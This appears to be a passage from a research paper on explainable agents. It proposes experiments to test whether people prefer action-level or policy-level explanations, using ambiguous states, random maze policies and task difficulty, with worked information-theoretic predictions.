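| The unexpected action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |

In the dishwasher example, the person has already seen the action and set the goal, but may not have noticed that the dishwasher door is closed. The ratings fit the interpretation that people prefer new information, because people gave low scores to what they already knew, whether specific or general, and high scores to the circumstance they may have missed. But the explanations that contained only the action or the goal gave no reason for the robot's choice, and a goal is not a full policy, so the ratings don't fairly compare specific explanations with general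 ones.

The survey article *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) presents a theoretical version of this idea. It proposes that a robot needs to explain itself when its policy differs from the one a user attributes to it, and it treats a question about one action as part of a question about the policy. A user who has misunderstood a single situation might then need only an explanation of that action, while one who has misunderstood the robot's priorities would need a broader one.

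Together, these studies make it likely that surprise affects whether people want an explanation, but none of them tested whether it affects the level of explanation they prefer.

### States where two strategies agree

Researchers could keep the current move obvious but leave participants something to learn about the strategy. They could do this with what Zhang and colleagues call an ambiguous state, where two strategies lead to the same move but to different moves in the next state.

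In their example, an engineer in the search-and-rescue grid moves east. An engineer that clears rubble as soon as it finds it would make this move, and so would one that explores every room before clearing any rubble. The engineer's next move would reveal which strategy it follows.

Suppose participants consider the two strategies equally likely, and some rooms are still unexplored. The invented explanations below all have 12 words and describe an engineer that clears rubble first.

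| Version | Explanation | Level | Uncertainty removed about the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | The engineer went east because the rooms it needs are over there. | Action | 0 bits |
| Specific | The engineer went east because that brings it closer to some rubble. | Action | 1 bit |
| General | The engineer always clears any rubble it finds before exploring new rooms. | Policy | 1 bit |

Comparing the vague and general versions would repeat the problem in the 2018 survey, since both readings predict that people will choose the general version. Comparing the specific and general versions is more useful because both versions reveal the next move. The strategy reading predicts that most people will choose the general version, while the novelty reading predicts a roughly even split.

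The general version also applies to later moves, which could give it an unfair advantage. Telling participants that the run ends after the engineer's next move could reduce that advantage.

However, participants may not consider the two strategies equally likely. In ambiguous states, GPT-4 tended to assume an immediate rescue, which led to errors when the agents were exploring first. It identified the exploring strategy in 90 per cent of 20 cases when given the agent's decision path, but in none when given sampled states or only the current situation.

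People may make the same assumption. If a participant is 90 per cent sure that the engineer clears rubble first, confirming this gives them only 0.15 bits of information, while learning that it explores first gives them 3.3 bits. Researchers could check for such expectations by asking participants to predict the next move before they read anything.

### Policies that common sense cannot guess

Another remedy is to make the agent's actions impossible to guess, as Narayanan and colleagues did by using random policies in their maze study. Each policy had up to four rules, and each rule assigned a random action to a combination of random limits on the agent's horizontal or vertical position. For example, the agent might move left if its horizontal position is below 5 or its vertical position is above 12.

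If participants considered the agent's five options equally likely, an explanation that revealed its next move would remove 2.3 bits of uncertainty, so it could hardly be trivial.

A follow-up to the maze study could test whether people prefer a rule that covers part of the maze or an explanation of one move, for both random and sensible policies. The strategy reading predicts that an equally large majority will prefer the rule in both cases. The novelty reading predicts that the majority will be smaller with random policies, or that people will prefer the explanation of one move.

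The drawback is that a random policy has no purpose. The agent moves left only because a rule requires it. Someone who likes policy-level explanations because they show what an agent is trying to achieve would lose that benefit, so a smaller majority wouldn't necessarily support the novelty interpretation.

An agent with an unusual goal would avoid this problem. For example, one of the Ms. Pacman agents that Towers and colleagues trained tried to die quickly, so its moves would look like blunders to most viewers even though they served a purpose. But the goal would also be surprising, so both readings would predict an advantage for an explanation of the whole strategy.

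### Crossing level with difficulty

The most direct test would vary the level of explanation and the difficulty of the task independently. The first experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is a useful model for this design. People solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares with the help of an AI's prediction, and only some received explanations. The researchers reasoned that an explanation might save little effort if a person could easily solve the maze alone. They varied whether people received an explanation, not its level, so a study of preferences would instead need to let people choose between an action-level and a policy-level explanation.

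The formula for pairwise choice can show what each reading predicts. Let the lead of the policy-level explanation be

U_policy − U_action = a + b × (N_policy − N_action)

where N is the number of bits each explanation provides about the agent's behaviour. The weight a measures how much people value policy level as such, and b measures how much they value news.

In the invented example below, the policy-level explanation always reveals which of two equally likely strategies the agent follows, so it provides 1 bit of information. The action-level explanation reveals the next move. In the medium task, one move has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The easy and hard tasks use the probabilities from the earlier example. The last three columns show the share of people who choose the policy-level explanation.

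| Task | News in the action-level explanation | Only level matters (a = 0.85, b = 0) | Only news matters (a = 0, b = 1.3) | Both matter (a = 0.5, b = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.35 bits | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 1.36 bits | 70% | 39% | 58% |
| Hard | 2 bits | 70% | 21% | 49% |

All three sets of weights predict the same majority in the easy task, so a study limited to a simple grid can't distinguish between them. In the hard task, the same majority would support the strategy reading, and a reversal would support the novelty reading. If the majority shrank without clearly reversing, that would suggest that people value both.

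If each person made one choice, about 15 people in the easy task and 15 in the hard one would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a reversal as large as the one in the table. Distinguishing 70 per cent from 49 per cent would take about 85 people in each task, slightly more than the whole sample in the 2018 survey. The larger study would be safer, since people may well value both.

Larger mazes would make the task harder, but they might also require longer policy-level explanations, making it unclear whether difficulty or length had affected preferences. A better test would keep the maze the same size and change its layout, for instance by adding junctions where several moves look equally good. Participants could predict each move before choosing between explanations, and the spread of their predictions would show whether the harder layout had made the best action less obvious.
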